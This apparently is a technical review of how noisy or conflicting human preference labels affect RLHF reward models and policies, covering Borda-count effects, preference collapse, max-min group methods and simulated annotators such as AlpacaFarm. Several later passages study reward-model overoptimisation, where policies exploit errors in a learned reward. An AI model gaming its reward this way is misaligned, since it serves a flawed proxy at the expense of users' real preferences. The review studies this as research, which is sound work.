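| X | 10 to 60% of users, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 to 90% of users, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% against X, 90% against Z | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 to everyone | 2 | 40% against X, 10% against Y | 0.33 |

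X has the highest average value and beats both alternatives, but the reward model gives Y the highest score because Y beats Z so often. Without Z in the dataset, X would come first. The Borda count averages users' rankings of the responses, so the result is the same whether a user's favourite is worth 10 or 3.

This also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for the Borda count in general. The resulting false labels wouldn't be random errors. For example, if X's supporters claimed to prefer Z to Y, the Borda counts would become 0.57 for X, 0.53 for Z and 0.40 for Y, and X would win.

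Ordinary noise is less harmful than conflict between user groups. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every response, the learned reward ranks responses by their average value. Conflict between groups breaks this condition because some responses divide users more than others do.

#### Later results

Shirali and colleagues extend the Borda result to DPO and show how much DPO's ranking depends on which responses the dataset contains. In one of their examples, raising a third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

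They also describe a tendency to favour mediocre options. In their example, one group of users strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same tendency in more positive terms, as favouring compromise responses over polarising ones. The tendency is weak here, since medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, and even mild regularisation would keep the policy from moving far.

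Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey to show that the problem occurs outside invented examples. The survey asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, and the researchers used the answers to estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The third of the four options ranked first by Borda count, although it was no group's favourite, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Because the researchers selected this question, the result shows that the two rankings can differ on real opinions but doesn't show how often they do.

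### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from such comparisons. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half of users and −1 to the rest, B has the higher average. If B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, A has the higher average. The labels split evenly in both cases, so they can't show which option has the higher average.

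Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, therefore tries to detect hidden context. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each response a range of scores. In one version, it outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the loss when A wins is

−log Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If a response wins and loses unpredictably, the model can fit this with a large s. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed scores. The share of the total variation in scores that the responses themselves account for, r², indicates how much hidden context a dataset contains.

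The experiment used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In the original data, models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

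| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

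The cautious versions of the two distributional models judge a response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution instead of its mean. Without this step, both models did worse than the ordinary one. With it, one chose the harmful response in 9 fewer pairs out of 187 than the ordinary model did, and the other in 22 fewer. Only the second improvement is clearly larger than chance. The researchers didn't train policies on these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is untested.

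Detection worked better. The version with a mean and deviation had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. But random flips should also lower r², because they make outcomes unpredictable, so a low value doesn't distinguish conflict from error. The loss also draws the two scores independently, as if a different person had judged each response. In a real conflict, the users who value one response most may be the ones who value the other least.

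Being cautious also means choosing between groups. Caution suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, where one serious objection should count for a lot. For the summaries, it would again favour medium length, because each alternative is worthless to some users.

### Preference collapse

A policy can misrepresent a divided population even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace this to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. By the rule already used for flipped labels, the best policy's odds of writing A rather than B are the reference odds times the odds in the labels to the power 1/β. For a pair on which 58% of labels favour A, this gives:

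| Reference policy's share of A | β | Trained policy's share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 96% |
| 90% | 1 | 93% |
| 10% | 1 | 13% |

The policy matches the labels only if β is 1 and the reference is evenly split. A small β exaggerates the majority's preference, and an uneven reference shifts the policy toward the response it already gives more often, even if that is the minority's choice. In the extreme case, called *preference collapse*, one side's preference almost disappears from the policy's responses.

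When Xiao and colleagues drew two responses at random from a reference policy, the policy often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length cause this, because each added word lowers a text's probability. The imbalance is therefore hard to interpret as a bias against an opinion, since a long answer has a tiny probability in any exact wording, but many wordings can express the same view.

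*Preference matching* replaces the penalty with −log π(y|x), which rewards varied responses. Training then maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp r(x, y). For the pair above, the policy chooses A 58% of the time. This is provably the only regulariser with this property, apart from variants that add terms that don't affect the solution.

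On real text, the pure version made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce gibberish, because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the reward model can't rule them all out. A conditional version applies the new term only to responses to which the reference policy gives a high enough probability, and keeps the old penalty for the rest. With Llama-2-7B and β = 1, it reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29%, from 2.23 to 1.57. The 41% reduction reported for OPT-1.3B was at β = 0.1, and the best reduction at β = 1 was 24%. In the Llama run, the average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or parts of words), and the measured diversity of responses fell, although the new term should increase it.

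Matching is also the wrong goal if the 42% of labels for B are mistakes, since the policy would give the worse response 42% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, but pooled labels don't show which prompts those are. Even where the groups do disagree, a matching policy's responses don't depend on who is asking, so a user who wants B gets B no more often than a user who wants A.

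## What happens when training tries to serve groups that conflict?

A single reward model trained on pooled labels mostly learns what the larger group wants. In a simulation in *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42% as the ratio between the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1. Methods that model each group separately can recover much of this loss, but researchers have mostly tested them on two or three artificial groups. When a group is tiny or its labels are noisy, a separate model of its preferences can be so inaccurate that it harms the other group as well.

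### One reward model, two groups

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play the annotators. They created three pairs of opposing groups by giving it different instructions:

- choose answers that an elementary school student could follow, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand;
- choose concise answers, or very informative ones;
- choose friendly and funny answers, or unfriendly ones.

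Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. Their consistency depended on how reliably GPT-4 followed its instructions, not on a chosen flip probability. For the first pair of groups, the researchers varied the ratio of users and trained one reward model on the pooled labels. The last column below weights their results by group size:

| Ratio | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Weighted by group size |
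|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The weighted accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. A developer who tested the reward model on a random sample of labels would see no problem, even though the model does worse than guessing for the minority. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a more extreme hypothetical example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Two equally large groups choose A with probabilities of 80% and 20%, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

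### What the impossibility result rules out

The drop in minority accuracy follows from how pooling works. Suppose two groups prefer A with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the first group supplies a share s of the labels. The pooled labels favour A with probability

s · p₁ + (1 − s) · p₂,

which differs from the first group's own probability by (1 − s)|p₁ − p₂|. With an 80:20 split, the pooled labels are four times as far from the minority's preferences as from the majority's.

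Chakraborty and colleagues extend this reasoning from labels to policies. They define a group's *alignment gap* as the difference between what it would get from a policy trained on its own reward and what it gets from one trained on the pooled reward. Both amounts include the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Their theorem puts this gap at no less than

C · d(1 − s)/β²,

where d measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and C depends on the reward model's features and on the policies. The guaranteed loss is largest for a small group with unusual preferences.

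The last step of the printed proof substitutes a bound into a squared term but mistakenly squares only part of the bound. Squaring all of it changes d(1 − s) to d²(1 − s)², which weakens the bound because d(1 − s) is less than 1. Small and distinctive groups still lose the most.

The researchers call this an impossibility result for a single reward model, but the same limit applies to any objective if the policy doesn't depend on who is asking. When groups conflict, such a policy can't satisfy everyone, and a different objective can only change how the loss is shared.

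### Sorting users and training for the worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts the users into groups. It uses a form of *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing each user's group and refitting the reward models:

1. Start with as many reward models as there are groups. The experimenter chooses the number.
2. For each user, multiply the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that user's labels. Assign the user to the model with the highest product.
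3. Refit each reward model to the labels of its assigned users.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process converges.

The method therefore needs data on which labels came from the same user, but not on which group the user belongs to. With 60 training users split evenly between two groups, it assigned all of them to the correct group by the fourth iteration.

The next stage trains one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

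maximise over π the minimum over groups u of [average r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀).

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that group's reward. When another group's score becomes the lowest, the updates switch to that group.

To evaluate the policies, GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts. Each cell gives the win rates for the majority and then the minority:

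| Training | Simple / expert | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| MaxMin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

At 6:1 and 10:1, pooled training left every minority with a win rate below 50%, so it made the policy worse for them than no training. MaxMin scored above 50% for all six groups. But the table has only one MaxMin result for each pair of groups, and the set-up described splits the users evenly. The fairest comparison is therefore with pooled training at 1:1, where MaxMin's advantage ranges from 0.8 to 8.0 points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

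The judge preferred MaxMin to the starting model in more than half the comparisons on both the friendly group's criterion and the unfriendly group's. One policy can hardly be both friendlier and less friendly than the starting model, so part of MaxMin's score probably reflects general quality, which both groups value.

Conflict was weaker still in a smaller experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, because a short, positive review could please everyone. The majority, 80% of users, wanted positive reviews of any length, and a sentiment classifier supplied their labels. The other 20% wanted short reviews, whatever the sentiment, and text length determined their labels. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were positive and short. Pooling can therefore neglect a minority's criterion even when satisfying it would leave the majority no worse off.

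### When the minority shrinks to one percent

A separate reward model for each group learns only from that group's labels. If a minority supplies 1% of 10,000 labels, its model has only 100 to learn from, and its estimation error is roughly ten times what it would be with all 10,000. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly in this situation and proposed a way for small groups to benefit from everyone's labels.

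Their reward model describes each response by a small number of traits, such as brevity or correctness, which all groups share. Each group then gives the traits its own weights. Formally, the parameters of group u are

θ_u = B · w_u,

where the matrix B defines the traits and the vector w_u contains the group's weights. Labels from every group help to estimate B, so the minority's labels mainly have to settle a few weights. The policy training still maximises the reward of the worst-off group, with an extra deduction for uncertainty in the reward estimates.

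The accompanying theorem's bound on the error in each group's reward is too optimistic. It shrinks as the total number of labels grows, however few come from that group. With enough labels from other groups, it would guarantee an accurate reward model for a group that supplied none, which is impossible because only the group's own choices can reveal its weights.

In the experiments, a scoring formula stood in for each group and labelled every pair without error, and the training method knew which group each label came from. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For maths problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The majority's other 80% was for brevity and the minority's for detailed, step-by-step reasoning. The table gives each group's average gold score:

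| Task and minority share | Minority, MaxMin | Minority, SharedRep | Majority, MaxMin | Majority, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Reviews, 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| Reviews, 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Maths, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Maths, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
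| Maths, 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| Maths, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

A max-min policy trained on the gold rewards scored 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority on reviews, and 0.415 and 0.784 on maths. With a 1% minority, MaxMin scored far lower for both groups, perhaps because the policy was optimising an inaccurate estimate of what the minority wanted.

SharedRep served both groups better than MaxMin on reviews at every minority share. On maths, it helped the minority most at a 5% share, scoring 0.288 to MaxMin's 0.137, but MaxMin served the minority better at 15% and 20%. MaxMin's maths scores jump between neighbouring shares by far more than the reported errors of 0.002 to 0.004. Those errors probably leave out variation between training runs, so the exact share at which MaxMin overtakes SharedRep is uncertain.

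A third task used dialogue. The majority weighted harmlessness at 70% and helpfulness at 30%, while the minority wanted only helpfulness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's gain and note that SharedRep's win rates were slightly higher for both groups. However, the majority already had the lower average score, so SharedRep did worse on the max-min criterion than the method it was meant to improve.

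### How noise within groups affects sorting

These tests either gave the method the groups or made them easy to find. A simple calculation shows how label noise makes the task harder. Suppose two groups disagree on every pair, and the method already has an accurate reward model for each. A user ends up in the wrong group if more than half of their labels contradict their own group's preferences:

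| Labels per user | 15% contradict the group | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% of users misassigned | 16% | 32% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 5% | 21% |
| 25 | Under 0.01% | 1.7% | 15% |

Only pairs on which the groups disagree count towards the number of labels, because labels on the other pairs don't help identify a user's group.

Misassigned users do the most damage to small groups. If 5% of 100 majority users and 5% of 10 minority users end up in the wrong group, the minority's group contains five majority users and nine or ten minority users, so about a third of it is misassigned. If the minority makes up only 1% of all users, the same error rate raises the misassigned share to 84%. Max-min training would then give priority to a group made up mostly of majority users with noisy labels.

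Taking group size into account reduces this problem but misplaces more minority users. With 15 labels per user, 30% noise and a 10:1 ratio, a sorting rule that starts by assuming each user is ten times as likely to belong to the majority would cut the share of majority users in the minority's group from 34% to 15%. But it would also place 13% of minority users with the majority, up from 5%.

#### Sixty raters and 971 comparisons

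Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, used 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20:

| Group | Preferred length | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 20–35 words | 85% |
| Technical and formal | 40–60 words | 80% |
| Detailed | 60–90 words | 85% |

Each rater judged 15 to 18 of 20 prompts, for a total of 971 comparisons. The researchers represented each response with 384 numbers for its text and one for its length, averaged these over the responses each rater preferred, and grouped the raters with a standard clustering algorithm. They then trained a separate reward model for each cluster but did not train any policies.

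The sorting only partly recovered the three groups, even though the lengths they prefer barely overlap. Its *adjusted Rand index*, which is 0 on average for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.443. One reason may be that length, the clearest difference between the groups, was only one of the 385 numbers used in the sorting.

Overall accuracy still rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three. For the three groups, it rose from 41.2% to 68.8%, from 56.2% to 63.5% and from 40.3% to 73.1%. A model that matched each group's rule perfectly would score about 83%, because the raters are only 80–85% consistent. The study's description of its setting as "noise-free" is therefore misleading.

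All three groups are the same size, so the imbalance under pooled training can hardly be caused by a majority dominating two minorities, as Gopinadh and colleagues claim. Chance is a more likely cause. The test set contained a quarter of the raters, or roughly 240 comparisons and 80 per group, so each group's accuracy has a standard error of more than 5 points. The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the reported narrowing of the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, from 15.9 to 9.6 points, could easily be.

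#### Clustering robot users

The robotics study by Kim and colleagues is closer to a realistic case. Its 30 scripted users label single clips good or bad, and each weights three qualities of movement differently, so even the best grouping leaves some disagreement within groups. Each user labels only 50 clips in two of the simulated tasks and 100 in the other two.

The PREC method first trains a network to predict how the robot's state changes from one step to the next. This requires no preference labels, so label noise can't affect it. PREC then keeps that network fixed and uses expectation-maximisation to sort the users into groups and fit a reward model to each group. When a group temporarily has few members, its reward model could overfit their labels, so every user also has a small influence on the other groups' reward models. Finally, PREC trains one policy per group.

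The researchers measured the quality of the grouping with the *silhouette score*, which compares how close users are to their own group and to the nearest other group, and has a maximum of 1. In a test with 50 labels per user, PREC scored 0.64 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.54 with five. The best alternatives scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.27, although they had direct access to the three qualities that determine the labels. They estimated each user's preferences separately before forming groups, and such estimates become unreliable when labels are scarce.

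With three or five policies, PREC also served users better than a single pooled policy or a separate policy for each user, whether measured by the average user, the worst-off 30% or the geometric mean across users. These advantages largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. With so few labels per user, modeling users as groups worked better than modeling each one individually.

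PREC's safeguards helped much more on Walker than on HalfCheetah. Without the pretrained network and the shared influence between groups, the worst-off 30% scored 0.188 on Walker, compared with 0.481 for the full method. On HalfCheetah, the score was 0.555 without them and 0.574 with the full method.

In practice, the number of groups is usually unknown. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose it, and Gopinadh and colleagues chose three after comparing how well the clusters separated with two to six groups. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) treats the number as something to learn along with the reward models, using a function that assigns each of N users to one of K clusters. Some clusters can be left empty, so this method could find fewer than K groups but not more.

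### Does max-min give small groups too much weight?

Suppose 99% of users value only response A, 1% value only response B, and each user's preferred response is worth 1 to them. Always giving A produces an average value of 0.99. A max-min policy would give each response half the time and lower the average to 0.5. Critics can fairly object that the max-min objective ignores group size, and the sorting example above shows that the group it favours might not be real.

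One reply is to combine worst-case and average performance. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the max-min idea directly to DPO and proposes the loss

(1 − χ) · (weighted average of the groups' DPO losses) + χ · (highest DPO loss of any group).

The setting χ runs from 0, which gives an ordinary weighted average, to 1, which counts only the worst group. Even a small χ can give a tiny group considerable influence. In the example with A and B, if the average weights the groups by size and the policy isn't told who is asking, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit probability of preferring A is 0.99(1 − χ) or one half, whichever is larger. With χ = 0.2 this probability is 79%, so the 1% minority has as much influence as a group of 21% would have under ordinary DPO.

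Noisy labels also raise a group's loss, so the group with the highest loss may not be the worst served. If 30% of a group's labels on clear-cut pairs are random flips, its average DPO loss can't fall below 0.61 on new labels, even if the policy serves the group perfectly. A group with 5% flips can reach 0.20. Training on the group with the highest loss would concentrate on the first group and could leave the policy almost indifferent on the second group's pairs, because the second group's loss stays below 0.61 until the policy's probability for the right response drops to about 55%. A fairer measure would subtract each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss, but that requires knowing how noisy the group's labels are.

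Mukherjee and colleagues estimate how many labels it takes to identify the worst-off group, which in their analysis is the group whose ideal policy is the most random. The number of labels grows with the inverse fourth power of the difference in randomness between the groups, so halving the difference requires 16 times as many labels. But the worst-off group can't always be the one with the most random ideal policy, because shifting the zero point of a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

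Sharing traits across groups, as SharedRep does, is another reply to the objection, but it addresses only inaccurate reward estimates. Even with perfect estimates, someone has to decide how much a group of 1% should count. Kim and colleagues evaluate policies on the worst-off 30% of users, or nine of the 30, which avoids focusing on a single tiny group.

### One policy, several, or one that adapts

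Instead of settling on a compromise, a developer can train one policy per group or a single policy that adapts to the user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) takes the adaptive approach. *Variational preference learning* (VPL) summarises each user's labels as a short list of numbers, z, and the reward model takes z as an additional input. Methods of this kind maximise

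average of log P(labels | z) − KL(q(z | labels), p(z)),

where q is the encoder's estimate of z for this user and p is a common starting distribution. The average is over values of z drawn from q. The first term favours values of z that predict the user's choices. The second keeps the estimate close to the starting distribution unless the labels justify moving away from it. A user with few or contradictory labels is therefore treated much like a typical user, which is a sensible default for most people but unhelpful for someone with unusual tastes.

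VPL requires no fixed groups, so it can represent users who fall between them, but in the robotics comparison it did worse than PREC with three or five policies. Kim and colleagues think 50 to 100 labels per user were too few to determine z, and they expect individual models to become more competitive when labels are plentiful. They also adapted VPL to their tasks themselves, so another implementation might do better.

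| | One compromise policy | One policy per group | One policy conditioned on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for training | Labels linked to users or groups | Labels linked to users or groups | Labels linked to users, ideally many from each |
| Data from a new user | None | Enough to choose a group | Enough to estimate individual preferences |
| Who loses | Under max-min, mainly larger groups whose preferences conflict with a small one's | Misassigned users and those between groups | Users with few labels or unusual tastes |
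| Effect of noise within groups | Can direct training towards the wrong group | Mixes the groups and misassigns users | Makes users look more typical than they are |

Training a separate policy for each group works best for users assigned to the right group, but it harms misassigned users the most. Suppose again that each group values only its own response. If 5% of users are misassigned, the average value is 0.95, compared with 0.5 from an even compromise, but the misassigned users get 0. Letting users switch groups would help if they notice that their policy doesn't suit them.

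The number of policies also matters for safety checks. Kim and colleagues give the example of medical exoskeletons in the United States, where regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer might be able to validate three or five policies, but hardly one for every patient. A single policy that adapts to its user would still need to be checked across the whole range of users. Wu and Bodhwani add that a change in behaviour isn't enough to show that a model has adapted correctly, because its response must also faithfully reflect the preference it was given.

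## How well do simulated annotators stand in for real people?

Simulated annotators have been fairly good at predicting which of several training methods works best with human labels. They are worse at predicting how well the trained policy will perform, and there is least evidence that they can represent particular people or groups. Direct comparisons with people are also less common than one might expect. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves.

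### AlpacaFarm's simulated crowd

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could develop a training method cheaply on simulated labels and then use it on human labels. To check whether this works, they ran the whole procedure twice, once with simulated annotators and once with crowdworkers.

Both versions started from the same policy, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. The model wrote two responses to each of 10,000 new instructions, and an annotator picked the better one. The human labels cost $3,000, while the simulated ones cost $6 per thousand.

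Of the 13 simulated annotators, five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Two of the GPT-4 annotators had instructions to favour long or short responses. The models often preferred whichever response came first, so the researchers randomised the order. They flipped 25% of the labels by replacing the annotator's choice with a coin toss on half of the pairs, which also halved the cost.

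Without the random label flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with that majority on 66%. With the flips, the simulated annotators' agreement should fall to about 57.5% (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.65). Dubois and colleagues argue that the flips don't make the annotators less faithful, because random flips leave the underlying preference unchanged.

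Even the human figure of 66% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If every pair were equally hard, 66% would mean each person picks the better response about 74% of the time. The simulated annotators match this figure, so they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, but the remaining disagreements could fall on entirely different pairs.

Comparing majorities removes some of the random variation. The majority of four simulated annotators contradicted the majority of four people on 38% of pairs without the flips and on 35% with them. Dubois and colleagues call this a low bias and set the human value to zero by definition. But judging from the 66% agreement, a second panel of four people would also disagree with the first on about 28% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and on up to 34% if people were certain about some pairs and guessed on the rest.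 By this measure, the simulated crowd was between slightly and clearly worse than a fresh human panel.

### Ranking the training methods

To rank the methods, the researchers had each model answer 805 instructions and compared its responses with Davinci003's. People judged the models trained on human labels, while the 13 simulated annotators, with no labels flipped, judged the models trained on simulated labels.

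| Model | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations (the starting policy) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
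| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. "Best of 1,024" samples 1,024 responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on responses selected in a similar way.

The rank correlation between the two columns was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. This figure includes the last four models, which the researchers did not train. These vary so much in quality that nearly any sensible judge would put GPT-4 first and the raw LLaMA model last. Without them the correlation was 0.94, because the two columns ranked the remaining six models in the same order except for one swapped neighbouring pair.

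Two of those six methods learned only from demonstrations, so only four test preference learning. These four ranked in the same order with simulated annotators as with real people, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. In the simulation, PPO scored 1.8 points higher than best-of-1,024, a gap about as large as the standard error of each score. The result is encouraging, but four methods are too few to justify the certainty that a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

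The researchers did not test DPO with people, although it is the method used in most of the text experiments on label noise and it tied with PPO in the simulation. They also dropped two other methods that did poorly in development, so the comparison can't reveal a method that people would have rated much higher than the simulated annotators did.

The best settings did not transfer as well as the ranking. For PPO, the researchers chose a value of β, which controls the penalty restraining the policy, that was ten times larger with human labels (0.02) than with simulated ones (0.002). They note that the right value depends on the scale of the learned reward and on when training stops.

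#### Ratings of robot movements

Kharyal and colleagues compared two methods that learn from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of comparisons. Their method, R4, draws one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and minimises the squared difference between rank and rating. The older method pushes all clips in a class towards the same predicted reward.

R4 learned faster or reached higher returns in three simulated tasks in which a program assigned the ratings. The researchers then asked eight people to rate 100 clips each in one or both of two tasks, and trained five reward models on each person's ratings for a task. R4 again performed best in both tasks, and its results were only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

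The program had divided the clips into classes by their built-in reward and supplied the same number from each class. People instead used between 4 and 12 classes, sometimes put a single clip in a class, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards. R4 still ranked first, which suggests that a ranking found with a rather unrealistic simulated annotator can hold for real people. But this is weak evidence, because two methods can be ranked in only two ways. The study also doesn't show whether each participant got the behaviour they wanted, because the policies were scored by the built-in reward.

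The human experiment by Ye and colleagues with workers under time pressure is another case in which the simulation had picked the right winner.

### How a consistent annotator hid overoptimisation

Dubois and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 with a single prompt and always taking its most likely answer. This setup agreed with people about as often as the pool of 13 simulated annotators did, but it was a worse simulator because it led to a wrong conclusion about how far to optimise a policy.

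With human labels, the win rate rose as the policy scored higher on the learned reward model, then fell. AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated annotators reproduced this overoptimisation. With the single GPT-4 annotator, the win rate kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, although PPO was better with human annotators.

This is probably because a consistent annotator is easy to imitate. A reward model trained on its labels makes few mistakes, so the annotator usually likes the responses that the model scores highly. A reward model trained on inconsistent labels makes more mistakes, and picking the best of 1,024 responses favours those whose quality the model overestimates. In this experiment, GPT-4 also judged the trained policies, so any preference of GPT-4's that people don't share would have counted as quality.

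Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed overoptimisation even with labels that always agreed with the gold reward, so it doesn't require noise. The GPT-4 curve might therefore have fallen with stronger optimisation. The curve shows only that the safe range of optimisation looked wider than it was.

The random flips mattered more than the variety of annotators. Without flips, the pool of 13 showed no overoptimisation either, while the single GPT-4 prompt did once the researchers added flips. They measured inconsistency by how often a new label contradicted the majority of three others from the same source:

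| Source of labels | Contradicts the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| Pool of 13 | 26% |
| Crowdworkers | 35% |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 43% |

The final simulator was therefore less consistent than the people it imitated. If errors are equally likely on every pair, flipping about 11% of the pool's labels would have matched the crowdworkers' consistency. That assumption seems reasonable here, because the same calculation for a flip rate of 25% gives 43%, which is what the researchers measured.

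Dubois and colleagues chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tried that produced overoptimisation. Since they tuned the simulator to produce overoptimisation, AlpacaFarm's result can't count as an independent prediction. They also tried 17.5%, which by this calculation already makes the labels less consistent than human ones, but it did not produce overoptimisation, whereas human labels did. Human errors may therefore do more damage than random ones, perhaps because they follow patterns that a reward model can learn.

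### Predicting how good a policy will be

The simulated win rates differ from the human ones by 5.9 percentage points on average, and by as much as 9.2. Some of the differences reverse the ranking of two models. PPO lost to Davinci003 more often than it won in the simulation, but won 55% of comparisons with human labels and judges. ChatGPT's win rate was 14.6 points higher than PPO's in the simulation, but 2.2 points lower with people. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for short answers, and both simulated and human annotators tended to prefer long ones.

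Gains over the starting policy were not consistently easier to predict. For PPO, the simulated gain of 10.1 points was close to the human gain of 10.8, but for expert iteration the simulated gain was 5.2 points and the human gain was 1.4.

These comparisons retrain each method on human labels before people judge it. A developer might want to skip that step and deploy a policy trained on simulated labels. Dubois and colleagues tested this with PPO, using people as judges throughout:

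| Training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting policy) | 44% |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 43% |

The simulator that reproduced overoptimisation trained a policy that people liked no better than the starting policy, although simulated judges had given PPO a gain of about 10 points, apparently for the same policy. The ranking of methods still held because the researchers retrained each method on human labels.

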